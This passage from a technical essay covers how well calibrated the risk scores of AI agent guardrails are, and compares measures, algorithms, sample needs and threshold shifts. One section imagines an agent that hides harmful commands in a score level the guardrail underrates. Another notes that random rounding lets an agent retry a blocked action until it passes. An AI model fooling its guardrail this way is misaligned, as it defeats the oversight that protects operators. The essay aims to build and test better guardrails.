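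But at a threshold just below 0.4, the guardrail blocks actions that are harmful only 20% of the time. Allowing them would reduce the loss by almost 0.2 on half of the actions, or almost 0.1 per action overall. An operator at a threshold just above 0.6 loses the same amount by allowing actions that are harmful 80% of the time. At a threshold of 0.5, remapping gains nothing, even though the ECE is 0.2. Hu and Wu use this case to show that ECE can greatly overstate the loss to a particular user.

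These savings count a harm as 1 and a block as t, which doesn't use the full range of payoffs the CDL allows. Suppose instead that the payoff is just under 2/3 for allowing a safe action, 1 for blocking a harmful one and 0 for a mistake. The threshold is still just below 0.4, but remapping now increases the payoff by about 0.167 per action, the most possible here for any problem with two choices.

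The CDL also covers decisions with more than two choices. Suppose the operator in this example can also send an action to a human reviewer, for a payoff of 0.61. Allowing a safe action or blocking a harmful one has a payoff of 1, and a mistake has a payoff of 0. If the scores were right, allowing an action scored 0.4 or blocking one scored 0.6 would have an expected payoff of 0.6. An operator who trusts the scores therefore sends everything to the reviewer. An operator who knew the true rates would allow the actions scored 0.4 and block those scored 0.6, for an expected payoff of 0.8, so the third choice raises the possible gain to 0.19.

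The gain rises from 0.19 towards 0.2 as the payoff from a review falls towards 0.6. No decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1 gives a gain above 0.2, so the CDL is 0.2. There is still no regret compared with a fixed action, because reviewing everything is the best fixed action.

Any guardrail with a CDL of zero is fully calibrated, since any score with the wrong rate would mislead some user. The CDL is also at least as large as the U-calibration error if both use the same range of payoffs, because always taking one action is equivalent to a particular remapping. Hu and Wu relate it to ECE by the bounds

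ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

Where the CDL falls between the two bounds depends on how spread out the scores are. Gopalan and Hu give an example at each extreme. If every score is 0.5 and the true rate is 0.5 + ε, all the errors affect the same decision, and the CDL is 2ε. If the scores are spread evenly over almost the whole scale and each is too high by ε, the CDL is only about ε², because any given threshold falls between the score and the true rate in only a small share of cases. With ε = 0.01, the CDL is 0.02 in the first example and about 0.0001 in the second.

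### How quickly the errors can shrink

Researchers compare these measures in online, or sequential, prediction. A forecaster makes T predictions, one at a time, and learns the outcome after each. An adversary chooses the outcomes to make the forecaster score as badly as possible. The forecaster must choose its predictions partly at random, because otherwise the adversary could choose "safe" whenever the prediction was at least 0.5 and "harmful" whenever it was lower.

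Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm for U-calibration uses only the outcomes so far. After n outcomes with an average harm rate of bₙ, it draws the next score at random so that

probability that the score is at most v = 1 / (1 + exp(−2n(v − bₙ)/√T)).

The scores vary widely at first and later cluster around the average. With T = 10,000 and an average near the middle of the scale, nearly all of the last scores are within 0.02 of the average.

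An operator with threshold v allows an action if its score is below v, so the formula also gives the probability that the operator allows it. Hedge, a standard learning algorithm that favours whichever choice would have done better so far, would allow the action with the same probability. Its total regret compared with the best fixed choice grows no faster than √T. Every operator therefore gets this guarantee at once, even though the algorithm isn't given their thresholds.

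Hu and Wu's algorithm for the CDL divides the scale into bins and tracks whether the scores in each bin have been too high or too low. Before each prediction, it puts more weight on the bins with the largest errors. It then draws a score from a distribution chosen so that neither outcome can add much to the weighted errors. This keeps the average error in a bin with n predictions to roughly 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors and rounding.

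The table below lists the bounds for the CDL and ECE from Gopalan and Hu's September 2025 survey. Each bound is a total over T predictions and omits its constant factor.

| Measure | Growth that an algorithm can guarantee | Growth that no algorithm can beat |
|---|---|---|
| U-calibration error | √T | √T |
| CDL | √T log T | √T |
| ECE | slightly slower than T^(2/3) | T^0.54389 |

The lower limit on the CDL comes from chance alone. If the outcomes are fair coin flips, no forecast can predict them, but one outcome will usually occur more often than the other by an amount on the order of √T.

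An example from Hu and Wu helps explain why the CDL can shrink faster than ECE. Suppose a forecaster makes a million predictions, with 1,000 in each of 1,000 evenly spaced bins, and the true rate in every bin differs from the score by about 0.032. The ECE is then about 0.032. For any one threshold, only the 63 or so bins within 0.032 of it can lead to wrong decisions, and their average regret is at most about 0.016 per prediction. The total regret is therefore at most about 1,000, or 0.001 per prediction, about a thirtieth of the ECE.

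The rates describe how the errors grow with the number of predictions, T, so they don't show which error will be smaller for a particular T. Ignoring constants, √T log T is larger than T^(2/3) until T reaches about 24 million. A low threshold t also requires a long sequence, because a guarantee is useful only if the regret per prediction is well below t. With regret of √T, the regret per prediction falls to 0.01 when T is 10,000, so at t = 0.01 the forecaster would need many more predictions than that.

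These algorithms also have limited value as guardrails because they don't use the proposed action as input. They show what a forecaster can achieve when nothing about the next outcome is predictable. A real guardrail can use the content of the command, but it usually gets no feedback on what a blocked action would have done.

Kleinberg and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster has low U-calibration error but is poorly calibrated. The first half of the events all happen, the second half don't, and each forecast is the average of the outcomes so far. A guardrail that estimated harm this way would lower its score only from 1 to 0.5 during the second half, even though every action in that half was safe. Its ECE would be about 0.35. Yet its U-calibration error approaches zero as the sequence gets longer, because at every threshold it does as well as the better of always blocking or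 always allowing.

### Which comparison suits a guardrail

If a guardrail's U-calibration error is zero, using it is no worse than having none, whatever the operator's threshold. That is a reasonable minimum, and the four-level guardrail fails it for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5. But when harm is rare, the base rate is usually below the threshold, so the guardrail is compared with allowing everything. The regret then depends only on the actions the guardrail blocks, and it is zero if those are dangerous enough on average, however many dangerous actions the guardrail allows.

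This is a particular problem if the AI agent can adapt to the guardrail. Kleinberg and colleagues say it may make sense to insist on full calibration when a strategic agent controls the outcome and cares how the user responds. In other cases, such as weather forecasting, they find it less clear what calibration offers beyond U-calibration. Work they cite shows that strategic opponents can exploit a user whose only guarantee is low regret against fixed actions. The opponents can't do this in the same way if the user also has low swap regret. Swap regret compares the user's choices with a policy that replaces each choice with another, such as allowing whatever the guardrail now blocks. Hu and Wu show that the CDL is the largest swap regret over all decision problems with bounded payoffs.

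An AI agent that tries to get the guardrail to allow its actions may be strategic in this sense. Suppose an agent discovers that the four-level guardrail underestimates the harm of commands in level B. It disguises more of its harmful commands as level B commands, which adds 798 harms to that level without changing the number of actions or their scores. With t = 0.01, the losses are as follows.

| Loss, in harms | Original example | After the agent adapts |
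|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 377 | 1,175 |
| Block everything | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Guardrail | 202 | 1,000 |
| Best use of the scores | 175 | 175 |

The true rate in level B is now 14.5%, but its score is still 0.008. The guardrail's loss has risen almost fivefold and has only now reached the loss from blocking everything. At this threshold, the guardrail still has no regret compared with the better fixed action. Its regret compared with the best use of the scores has risen from 27 to 825, so that comparison would have revealed the problem much earlier.

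If the CDL is low, an operator can take the scores at face value. When harm counts as a loss of 1 and a block as a loss of t, where t is the threshold, trusting the scores loses at most the CDL more per action than the best use of them, for any t. As with the rates, the CDL has to be low compared with the threshold.

Taking the worst case over all decision problems can also exaggerate an error that would not affect any actual operator. The largest regret of the original four-level guardrail at any threshold is 300 harms, at t = 0.5, and comes entirely from level D. If every operator's threshold is between 0.001 and 0.02, the largest regret is 45 harms, at t = 0.02, and comes entirely from level C. An engineer who knows a plausible range of thresholds should therefore take the maximum regret over that range, which will be smaller than the CDL and show which errors are worth correcting.

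Another drawback of the CDL is that engineers can lower it by discarding information. Hu and Wu give an example in which half of the outcomes are positive and have scores slightly above 0.5, while the rest have scores slightly below. If the positive outcomes are harms, these scores separate harmful actions from safe ones perfectly. But a guardrail with a threshold of 0.51 would allow every action, and remapping the scores would reduce its loss by about a quarter of a harm per action, so the CDL is high. Rounding every score to 0.5 would lower the CDL to zero, but the guardrail could no longer distinguish harmful actions from safe ones, and its loss per action at t = 0.5 would rise from 0.25 to 0.5.

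By contrast, the U-calibration error is zero before and after rounding. Neither measure would reveal the lost information, so a comparison of two guardrails should also include their total losses at the relevant thresholds. Gopalan and Hu note that the CDL, like ECE, can change sharply when the scores change very slightly, and that estimating it can require very many samples.

### Calibrated scores are not equally useful to everyone

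Even with a CDL of zero, a guardrail may help some operators much more than others, because an operator benefits only from distinctions that lead to different decisions.

Suppose two guardrails each sort the actions from the four-level example into two groups and give each group its true rate as a score. One guardrail scores level D at 0.2 and the other three levels at about 0.0018. The other scores B and D at about 0.039, and A and C at about 0.0011. Both are fully calibrated, so each has a CDL of zero.

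| Loss, in harms | t = 0.01 | t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 377 | 377 |
| Guardrail that separates D | 187 | 277 |
| Guardrail that groups B with D | 175 | 377 |

An operator with a threshold of 0.01 would prefer the guardrail that groups B with D, because it also blocks B. At a threshold of 0.1, that guardrail allows every action, including the level D actions with a 20% chance of harm, because the group's score is only 0.039. The other guardrail blocks D and saves 100 harms. Recalibration can't improve either guardrail, because their scores already match the true rates. A fully calibrated guardrail with a separate score for each of the four levels would match the better of the two at both thresholds, with losses of 175 and 277.

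## Testing calibration when harms are rare and blocked actions go unobserved

The examples so far have given the true rate of harm at each score. In practice, an engineer has to estimate these rates from a sample of actions with known outcomes, very few of which will be harmful. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) requires a measure of calibration error to be testable, meaning that engineers can estimate it reliably from a finite sample, and actionable, meaning that a small value guarantees good decisions. The measures with the strongest guarantees tend to be the hardest to estimate.

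### Why ECE and distance from calibration fall short

ECE is actionable because it limits the regret at every threshold. But if scores rarely repeat, no sample is large enough to estimate it reliably. Suppose a guardrail gives every action a slightly different score, all very close to 0.01. In one case, each action has a 1% chance of causing harm. In another, a randomly chosen 1% of the possible scores always lead to harm and the rest never do. We can't tell these cases apart from a sample in which no score repeats, yet the ECE is about zero in the first and 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198 in the second.

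If no score repeats, a sample looks the same in both cases, with harm following about 1% of actions in no visible pattern. So any estimate has the same average in both, and it must be badly wrong in at least one. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) give a general version of this result in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, for the squared calibration error, the average of (c(s) − s)². For any estimation method, some pattern of harm makes the average estimate wrong by at least s(1 − s)/2, where s is any score inside an interval that the guardrail's scores fill. At s = 0.01 this is about 0.005, and more data doesn't reduce it.

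The problem disappears if the guardrail gives only a few distinct scores, because the engineer can then estimate the rate of harm at each one. Rossellini and colleagues prove that a procedure can guarantee a low ECE for every distribution only if the model it returns usually has a limited number of distinct scores. Standard models such as logistic regression don't meet this condition.

Distance from calibration is the average amount by which the scores would have to move to match the nearest fully calibrated predictor. It has the opposite weakness, because engineers can estimate it well but a small value doesn't guarantee good decisions. Rossellini and colleagues show this with an example that can be adapted to a guardrail with t = 0.01. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 actions are harmful, and that the guardrail gives each harmful action a score of 0.0099 and each safe one a score of 0.0101.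 Moving every score to 0.01 would make the guardrail fully calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.0001. Yet the guardrail allows every harmful action and blocks every safe one, for a loss of 1,000 + 99,000 × 0.01 = 1,990 harms. Blocking everything would roughly halve that loss, and reversing every decision would reduce it to 10.

A small distance from calibration means that a slight adjustment to the scores would make them calibrated, but that adjustment can move any number of actions across the threshold.

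### Cutoff calibration error

Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure between these two. For any interval of scores, an engineer can add up the harms from actions with scores in the interval, subtract the sum of those scores, and divide by the total number of actions. The cutoff calibration error is the largest absolute value this can take:

cutoff calibration error = largest |average of (y − s) × 1(s in I)| over all intervals I,

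where 1(s in I) is 1 for scores inside the interval and 0 for the rest.

In the original four-level example, the scores in level A are right. Among 100,000 actions, those in level B cause 24 more harms than their scores predict, those in level C cause 45 fewer and those in level D cause 300 fewer. The worst interval contains C and D, with a combined error of 345 harms, so the cutoff calibration error is 0.00345. The ECE is slightly higher, at 0.00369, because it adds absolute errors, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel.

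The scores below the threshold form an interval, so the forecast of harm from allowed actions is wrong by at most the cutoff calibration error per action, counting both allowed and blocked actions. The same bound applies to the forecast for blocked actions, and both bounds hold at every threshold. A guardrail with a small cutoff calibration error is therefore close to decision calibrated for every operator.

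The operator also knows that moving the cutoff would save little. Suppose the guardrail started blocking at a lower score u instead of t. It would block N more actions, all with scores between u and t, and save the harm they cause minus N × t. Each of their scores is below t, so this saving is less than the harm they cause minus the sum of their scores, and the cutoff calibration error limits that difference. A similar argument applies to raising the cutoff. Rossellini and colleagues prove a more general bound of twice the cutoff calibration error for every remapping that only rises or only falls with the score.

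They argue that these are the right remappings to consider because no one would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain was between 20% and 50%. But a guardrail's calibration curve can have this shape. It does in the four-level example, where moving the cutoff removes at most 15 of the 27 harms' worth of regret.

To estimate this quantity, the engineer computes it on a sample of n actions. By Rossellini and colleagues' bound, the result is within about 22.4/√n of the true value with 95% confidence. This guarantee is weak for a guardrail with a low threshold. With 100,000 actions, the margin is 0.07, seven times a threshold of 0.01, and a margin of 0.001 would require about 500 million actions.

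The bound covers every distribution, including those in which harm is common, so the actual error is much smaller than the bound when harm is rare. In the four-level example, the number of harms per 100,000 actions varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 18, or 0.00018 per action. An engineer could find a more realistic margin by simulating outcomes many times as if the scores were right and recording the largest error over all intervals each time.

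### What recalibration can guarantee

Rossellini and colleagues also prove a bound for the nondecreasing curve fitted by isotonic regression. After the curve is fitted to n actions, the cutoff calibration error is at most about 35.4/√n with 95% confidence. The bound is 0.035 for a million actions, so its constants again make it too weak for low thresholds. But it does show that the error must shrink towards zero as n grows, whatever the shape of the true curve.

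Platt scaling has no such guarantee. It fits a two-parameter, S-shaped logistic curve to the outcomes, but the true calibration curve may have another shape. Rossellini and colleagues give an example with four equally common scores, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, in which Platt scaling leaves the model miscalibrated even with unlimited data. They propose a modified version with the same kind of guarantee as isotonic regression.

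Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) also prove, in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, that with enough data, a single curve fitted by isotonic regression does nearly as well as the best nondecreasing remapping for every bounded proper scoring rule at once. A guardrail can therefore use one fit for all thresholds and do nearly as well as if a separate cutoff were fitted for each.

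### Limiting the ways to reinterpret the scores

The CDL, the largest gain from any remapping of the scores in any bounded decision problem, is as hard to estimate as ECE. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using perfectly calibrated scores spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Every score in a sample is different, so a remapping can replace each one with the outcome that followed it. This appears to reduce squared error by at least 1/9 per case, however large the sample, although the true reduction is zero.

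Gopalan and colleagues avoid this by allowing only a chosen set of remappings. The amount of data needed depends on how flexible the set is at a single threshold, measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of scores for which the remappings can produce every possible pattern of allowing and blocking. A sample proportional to d/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, is enough to estimate the restricted CDL to within ε. Any method needs at least about √d cases, even just to tell perfect calibration from a large error.

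For nondecreasing remappings, d is 1, because none of them can block the lower of two scores and allow the higher. A larger set of remappings can block up to r separate intervals of scores, and its d is 2r. In the four-level example, blocking B and D but not C takes two intervals, so at t = 0.01 a test with r = 2 could find all 27 harms' worth of regret, while a test limited to nondecreasing remappings could find only 15.

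Smoothness doesn't help in the same way. Gopalan and colleagues consider remappings that never move two scores farther apart than they were. Such a remapping can cross the threshold repeatedly by small amounts, so it can produce any pattern of blocked and allowed scores. The VC dimension is therefore infinite, and no finite sample is enough.

If the restricted CDL is small, no remapping in the chosen set would reduce losses much in any bounded decision problem. A remapping outside the set could still reduce them a lot, so the engineer has to decide in advance how irregular the calibration curve could plausibly be.

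### Rounding the scores before acting

Bairaktari and colleagues instead keep every remapping but change how the operator uses the scores. An engineer computes their measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), as follows.

1. Choose a grid of multiples of 1/m, where m is a power of two.
2. Round each score at random to the grid point just above or just below it, with probabilities that leave its average unchanged.
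3. Compute a close approximation to the CDL of the rounded scores, ignoring errors of up to 1/m that the rounding may have caused.
4. Take the larger of this result and 1/m.
5. Repeat for other grids and keep the smallest value.

The operator must round scores the same way before comparing them with the threshold. The regret is then at most four times the SCDL, even compared with remappings that reverse the order of the rounded scores. Cutoff calibration error allows only a weaker conclusion.

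However, rounding can cause substantial regret when the threshold is low. On a grid of 1/64, a score of 0.001 becomes 1/64 with probability 6.4% and 0 otherwise. Since 1/64 is above a threshold of 0.01, the guardrail would block about 5,760 of the 90,000 actions in level A, with a regret of about 52 harms. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.001 per action, the SCDL has to be 0.00025 or less, which requires a grid at least as fine as 1/4,096. Random rounding also lets an agent repeat a blocked action until it gets through. Bairaktari and colleagues describe a version that always rounds down, which avoids this and keeps the same guarantees, but it can change sharply when the scores shift slightly.

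Bairaktari and colleagues also show how much cutoff calibration error can understate regret when an operator has many possible responses, such as allowing, logging, asking for review and blocking. They cite a result by Roth and Shi that the regret is at most the cutoff calibration error times a factor that grows with the number of responses. If the number of responses is unlimited, no guarantee on regret can be better than the cutoff calibration error raised to the power 2/3. Bairaktari and colleagues credit ChatGPT Pro with finding this exponent and its proof, which they checked.

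The proof uses errors that alternate in sign. Suppose 3% of actions have one of ten evenly spaced scores between 1/3 and 2/3, with 0.3% at each, and the true rates are alternately 1/3 above and below the scores. All other actions have a score and a true rate of zero. Errors at neighbouring scores cancel, so the cutoff calibration error is only 0.001, while the ECE is 0.01.

The next table shows how fast the estimation error shrinks for a calibrated predictor, according to Bairaktari and colleagues. The last column ignores constant factors, so it is useful only for comparing the measures. Smooth calibration error is closely related to distance from calibration, and its square root is actionable if the operator blurs the scores before using them.

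| Measure | Estimation error with n actions | Actions for an error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| CDL | does not shrink | no number is enough |
| Square root of smooth calibration error | n^(−1/4) | 1 trillion |
| Binned ECE | n^(−1/3) | 1 billion |
| SCDL | n^(−1/2) log n | 390 million |
| Cutoff calibration error | n^(−1/2) | 1 million |

In simulations with 1,000 cases, SCDL estimates varied least in three of four settings. When Bairaktari and colleagues reversed a model's predictions, so that higher scores meant lower risk, cutoff calibration error no longer correlated with regret, but SCDL still correlated moderately. The threshold was 0.35 and the outcomes were common, so the results provide little evidence of how either measure behaves when harm is rare.

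### Comparing neighbouring scores

Chatterjee and Barber's measure, rankECE, needs no bins or grid. The engineer sorts the sample by score, multiplies each action's error y − s by that of the next action, adds up the products and divides by n. If the scores are calibrated, the errors are due to chance and the products average to zero. Neighbouring actions have almost the same score, so if the scores in that part of the scale are too high or too low, both errors tend to have the same sign and the products are positive on average.

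The result estimates the squared calibration error. On average it is never too high, and it is too low by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total amount by which c(s) − s rises and falls across the scale. Binned estimates can be too high on average. For fully calibrated scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, sorting 1,000 actions into 100 bins gives an average squared error of about 0.017, as if the scores were typically wrong by 0.13. In tests on four models that judged whether product reviews were positive, rankECE was closer overall than the binned estimates to a reference value from 50,000 reviews, though ten bins worked well for two of the models.

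Chatterjee and Barber prove that the regret is at most

√(rankECE + 8(M + 1)/n)

compared with any remapping made up of M rising or falling pieces. An operator can therefore conclude from a small value and a large sample that even a fairly irregular remapping would save little. The square root makes this demanding, since a regret of 0.001 requires a rankECE below one in a million. Their general bound on the sampling error would require about 9 trillion actions to confirm a value that small.

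They also provide a test of whether a model is perfectly calibrated, which accounts for how much the outcomes should vary. It would work badly on a guardrail like the one in the four-level example. Suppose level D's scores were right, with a true rate of 0.5, and the scores varied slightly within each level. The errors in B and C would still cause regret equal to 27 harms. With 100,000 labelled actions, those errors would raise rankECE by about 0.000008, while chance variation, nearly all from level D, has a standard deviation of 0.00008. At the usual 5% significance level, the test would detect the errors in about 6% of samples, hardly more often than it would reject a perfectly calibrated guardrail.

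Cutoff calibration error, which adds up errors over an interval, works much better than rankECE when harms are rare and errors persist over a range of scores. The scores of the 3,000 actions in level C predict 60 harms, give or take about 8, but those actions cause about 15. The difference is obvious in the total, but rankECE uses only products of neighbouring errors, and most of those come from pairs of safe actions.

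### How many labelled actions a check needs

All these measures depend on having enough harms to count. To estimate a true rate p to within a margin e at 95% confidence, an engineer needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e²

labelled actions, meaning actions with known outcomes, at the score in question. For a rate of 0.01 and a margin of 0.005, this is about 1,500. For a rate of 0.0001 and a margin of 0.00005, it is about 154,000. Both samples would contain about 15 harms, because a margin of half the rate always takes about that many. A margin of a tenth of the rate takes about 384.

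The formula treats chance variation as symmetric, which is inaccurate for so few harms. If 15 of 1,500 actions cause harm, a more exact 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.0056 to 0.0165. The upper limit, which matters more for safety, is farther from the estimate than the formula implies.

Checking the sign condition can take much less data, because the engineer only needs to know whether the true rate is above or below the threshold. For the four-level guardrail with t = 0.01, the formula gives these numbers when the margin equals the distance from the true rate to the threshold.

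| Level | True rate | Distance from threshold | Labelled actions | Regret, in harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.012 | 0.002 | 11,400 | 12 |
| C | 0.005 | 0.005 | 760 | 15 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.19 | 17 | 0 |

Even with these samples, the interval would exclude the threshold only about half the time. Level B needs nearly twice the 6,000 actions it contains, but its regret per action is also small. Wrong decisions are generally hardest to detect when their regret per action is smallest.

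For level A, the engineer can use the rule of three. If none of n actions causes harm, the true harm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a rate of p gives no harms with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With a harm budget of 1%, about 300 actions without harm are enough to show that the rate is within budget. A threshold of 0.0001 requires about 30,000.

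This method needs few labels to find the most dangerous error in the earlier examples, where level A's score was 0.001 but its true rate of harm was 0.03. A sample of 300 such actions would contain about nine harms, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 9,000. Since the guardrail scores every action, the engineer can use the scores to choose which ones to label. They should include a few hundred with the lowest scores.

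### What the operating logs leave out

These calculations assume that the engineer can find out whether any chosen action would cause harm. But when a guardrail blocks an action, no one sees what the action would have done, so the logs contain scores for all actions but outcomes only for the allowed ones. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because the decisions determine which cases get a label, or one-sided feedback, because only allowing an action reveals its outcome. Banks have the same problem, since they never learn whether the loan applicants they refused would have repaid.

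An engineer can use the logs to look for missed harm. In the four-level example, the scores of allowed actions predict 138 harms, and the logs would show about 162 if someone noticed and recorded every harm. But the engineer can't measure overcaution from the logs, because they don't show whether the 3,000 actions blocked in level C have a true harm rate of 0.02, as their scores indicate, or 0.005. The logs give only an upper limit of 40 harms for 4,000 blocks, since no block can have a regret above t.

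The missing outcomes also affect recalibration, because a curve fitted to the logs has no data above the cutoff. Its values there depend entirely on the fitting method's assumptions. Repeated fitting can also make a guardrail steadily more cautious. Suppose a new kind of command has a true harm rate of 0.005, and the guardrail estimates the rate from the first 100 uses. There is a 39% chance of at least one harm, which would bring the estimate to 0.01 or more. The guardrail would then block the command and collect no more outcomes, so it could never correct the estimate. If it instead underestimates a command's risk, it keeps allowing the command and eventually observes the harms.

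### Recovering the missing outcomes

One remedy is to run blocked actions in a simulation, such as a copy of the company's systems with no connection to the real ones. The engineer can run an action many times under different conditions to estimate that particular action's probability of harm, as Shi and colleagues did for the robot's pushes. This assumes that harm is as frequent in the simulation as in reality, which is plausible for a command that deletes files but less so for an email whose effect depends on its reader. The engineer can partly check the assumption by running allowed actions in the simulation and comparing the results with the logs, but only for scores below the cutoff.

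Another is to ask experts whether a blocked action would have caused harm. This requires their errors to be very rare or their error rates to be known precisely. Suppose experts recognise every harmful action but also label 1% of safe ones as harmful. In level C, where the true rate is 0.005, they would label about 1.5% of actions harmful, and the blocks would seem justified. If f is the share of safe actions that experts wrongly label, the engineer can correct the result:

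true rate = (labelled rate − f)/(1 − f).

With f = 0.01, this gives the right answer of 0.005. But if the engineer believed f was 0.005, the corrected rate would be 0.01, exactly at the threshold. To estimate f, the engineer could mix allowed actions with known outcomes in with the blocked ones, and hide both the scores and the guardrail's decisions from the experts. This again assumes that experts judge blocked actions as accurately as allowed ones, but blocked actions may be harder or easier to judge.

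The most direct remedy is to release some blocked actions at random and see whether they cause harm. If the guardrail releases each one with a known probability q, each harm that follows represents 1/q harms among the blocked actions. With q = 0.05, each counts as 20. The choice has to be random, because if a person approves the actions that look safest, those actions will cause harm less often than the other blocked ones. As with any random rule, the guardrail also has to store its decisions.

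Checking level C in this way would take about 760 released actions. At a release rate of 5%, the guardrail would release 150 level C actions for every 100,000 actions it processed, so it would need to process about 500,000. If the true harm rate is 0.005, the released actions would cause about 4 harms and avoid blocks equivalent to 7.6 harms, for a net gain of about 4. If the scores are right and the rate is 0.02, the released actions would cause about 15 harms, for a net loss equivalent to 7.6 harms.

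Releasing blocked actions to observe their outcomes may be acceptable if the possible harm is a deleted scratch file, but not if it is a deleted customer database. Operators can therefore release only low-stakes actions, and the results apply only to those. Using these results to correct the scores of high-stakes actions assumes that the scores are wrong by the same amount for both kinds of action, and the experiment provides no evidence for this.

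An operator can sometimes get the missing outcomes without an experiment, from another operator with a higher threshold. If a bank blocks actions scored 0.01 or higher and a games studio blocks only those scored 0.05 or higher, the studio's logs contain outcomes for scores between the two. The bank can use them if an action with a given score is as likely to cause harm on its own systems as on the studio's. Neither company has outcomes for scores of 0.05 or higher. For high-stakes actions in that range, the bank has to rely on simulation or expert judgement, which it can check against real outcomes only at lower scores.

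## Deliberately pessimistic estimates and shifted thresholds

An operator who can't measure the error in a guardrail's scores may prefer to make sure it errs towards blocking. The operator can lower the blocking threshold or have the guardrail raise its scores. If the shift is the same for every action, the two methods are equivalent, so lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.03 blocks the same actions as adding 0.02 to every score. Deciding how large the shift should be is the hard part.

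### Lowering the cutoff to limit the worst regret

Rothblum and Yona assume that the operator knows only the threshold t and a limit ε on the calibration error. For each cutoff, they work out the largest regret, relative to the best other cutoff, that any guardrail within that limit could have on any set of actions. They then choose the cutoff with the smallest such regret.

Their medical example had a treatment threshold of 0.05 and a predicted risk of 0.04. If blocking takes the place of treatment, a guardrail that applied the threshold directly to its scores would allow an action scored 0.04. Suppose the maximum calibration error, which is the largest distance between c(s) and s at any score, is at most ε.

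| Limit ε | Possible true rates | Largest regret from allowing | Largest regret from blocking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | allow |
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 | allow |
| 0.06 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | either |
| 0.07 | 0 to 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.05 | block |

The regret from blocking can't exceed t, here 0.05, but the regret from allowing can, and it does once ε exceeds 0.06.

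The same comparison gives the general rule for low thresholds. If s is at least ε, the true rate can be as much as ε above or below s. The largest regret is then s + ε − t from allowing and t − s + ε from blocking. Blocking has the smaller of the two when s is above t, so the cutoff stays at t. If s is below ε, the largest regret from blocking is t, because the true rate can't be negative, and blocking is better when s is above 2t − ε.

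Rothblum and Yona's full solution covers both this measure and ECE.

| Threshold | Cutoff if the maximum error is at most ε |
|---|---|
| t ≤ ε/2 | 0 |
| ε/2 ≤ t ≤ ε | 2t − ε |
| ε ≤ t ≤ 1 − ε | t |
| 1 − ε ≤ t ≤ 1 − ε/2 | 2t − (1 − ε) |
| t ≥ 1 − ε/2 | 1 |

| Threshold | Cutoff if the ECE is at most ε |
|---|---|
| t < ε | 1 + ε − ε/t, or the bottom of the scale if this is lower |
| ε < t < 1 − ε | t |
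| t > 1 − ε | εt/(1 − t), or 1 if this is higher |

At very high thresholds the cutoff moves up, because a needless block is then the worse mistake. A guardrail against serious harm has a low threshold, so its cutoff only moves down.

A limit on ECE is weaker than a limit on the maximum error, because ECE is an average and a few actions could account for all of it. Suppose a share ε/(1 − u) of all actions have scores just below the cutoff u, and every one of them causes harm. The ECE is then ε, and the regret per action is ε(1 − t)/(1 − u). Setting this regret equal to t, the largest regret from blocking, gives the formula in the table. With t = 0.05, the cutoff stays at 0.05 until ε reaches 0.05. It falls to 0.031 when ε is 0.051 and reaches 0 when ε is about 0.053.

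For low thresholds, the method therefore means either trusting the scores or blocking everything. With t = 0.01, an ECE limit below 0.01 leaves the cutoff unchanged, and a limit above about 0.0101 lowers it to the bottom of the scale. Whenever ε is larger than t, blocking everything has the same worst-case regret as the recommended cutoff. Rothblum and Yona's formula gives the highest of several cutoffs with equal worst-case regret.

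The choice of error measure can also matter more than the method. The original four-level guardrail has an ECE of 0.00369, and a limit at that value leaves the cutoff at 0.01 and the loss at 202 harms. Its maximum error is 0.3, which occurs in level D and never affected a decision. A limit of 0.3 would lower the cutoff to 0 and raise the loss to 1,000 harms. But if the true rate in level A rose to 0.03, as in the changed example, the ECE would be about 0.03. An operator who had expected that much error would block everything, and the loss would be 1,000 harms instead of 2,812.

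To rule out missed harm, the guardrail needs a cutoff of t − ε, so that it blocks an action at the threshold even if the score is too low by ε. With t = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, this safety margin blocks the action scored 0.04, which the rule that minimises the largest regret allows. Bengio and colleagues propose such margins for deciding whether a probability lies within a given range. At t = 0.01, a margin is useful only if the error is known to be well below 0.01.

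### The test on brain-injury data

Rothblum and Yona tested their cutoffs on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries in two trials of the drug tirilazad. About 23% died within six months. A logistic regression fitted to a random 80% of the patients predicted these deaths fairly well, and acting on its predictions was better than treating everyone or no one at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.4.

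They first gave each formula the model's actual calibration error on the test patients, and repeated this for 100 random splits of the data. Compared with the ordinary threshold, the cutoff based on ECE did slightly better, while the one based on maximum error often did worse. Few patients had high predicted risks, so the calibration error there was large, and the maximum-error formula also applied it to low risks, where the model was useful. Level D causes the same problem in the four-level example.

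Next, they varied the share of patients used for training from 20% to 80% and set ε to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. With little training data, the shifted threshold avoided losses that the ordinary threshold caused. With more data, a large ε removed much of the model's benefit. These results are averages over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, so they provide little evidence about thresholds near 0.01.

The last test was the closest to applying a guardrail to unfamiliar actions. It used a model trained without data on which patients had suffered hypoxia, a lack of oxygen, before or at admission. The model was much less well calibrated for patients with hypoxia, and at some thresholds using it was worse than having no model. The ECE cutoff with ε = 0.2 removed nearly all of this harm. But an operator would have to choose ε before knowing how badly the model would perform, and too large a value has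 its own drawback.

### Taking the highest plausible estimate

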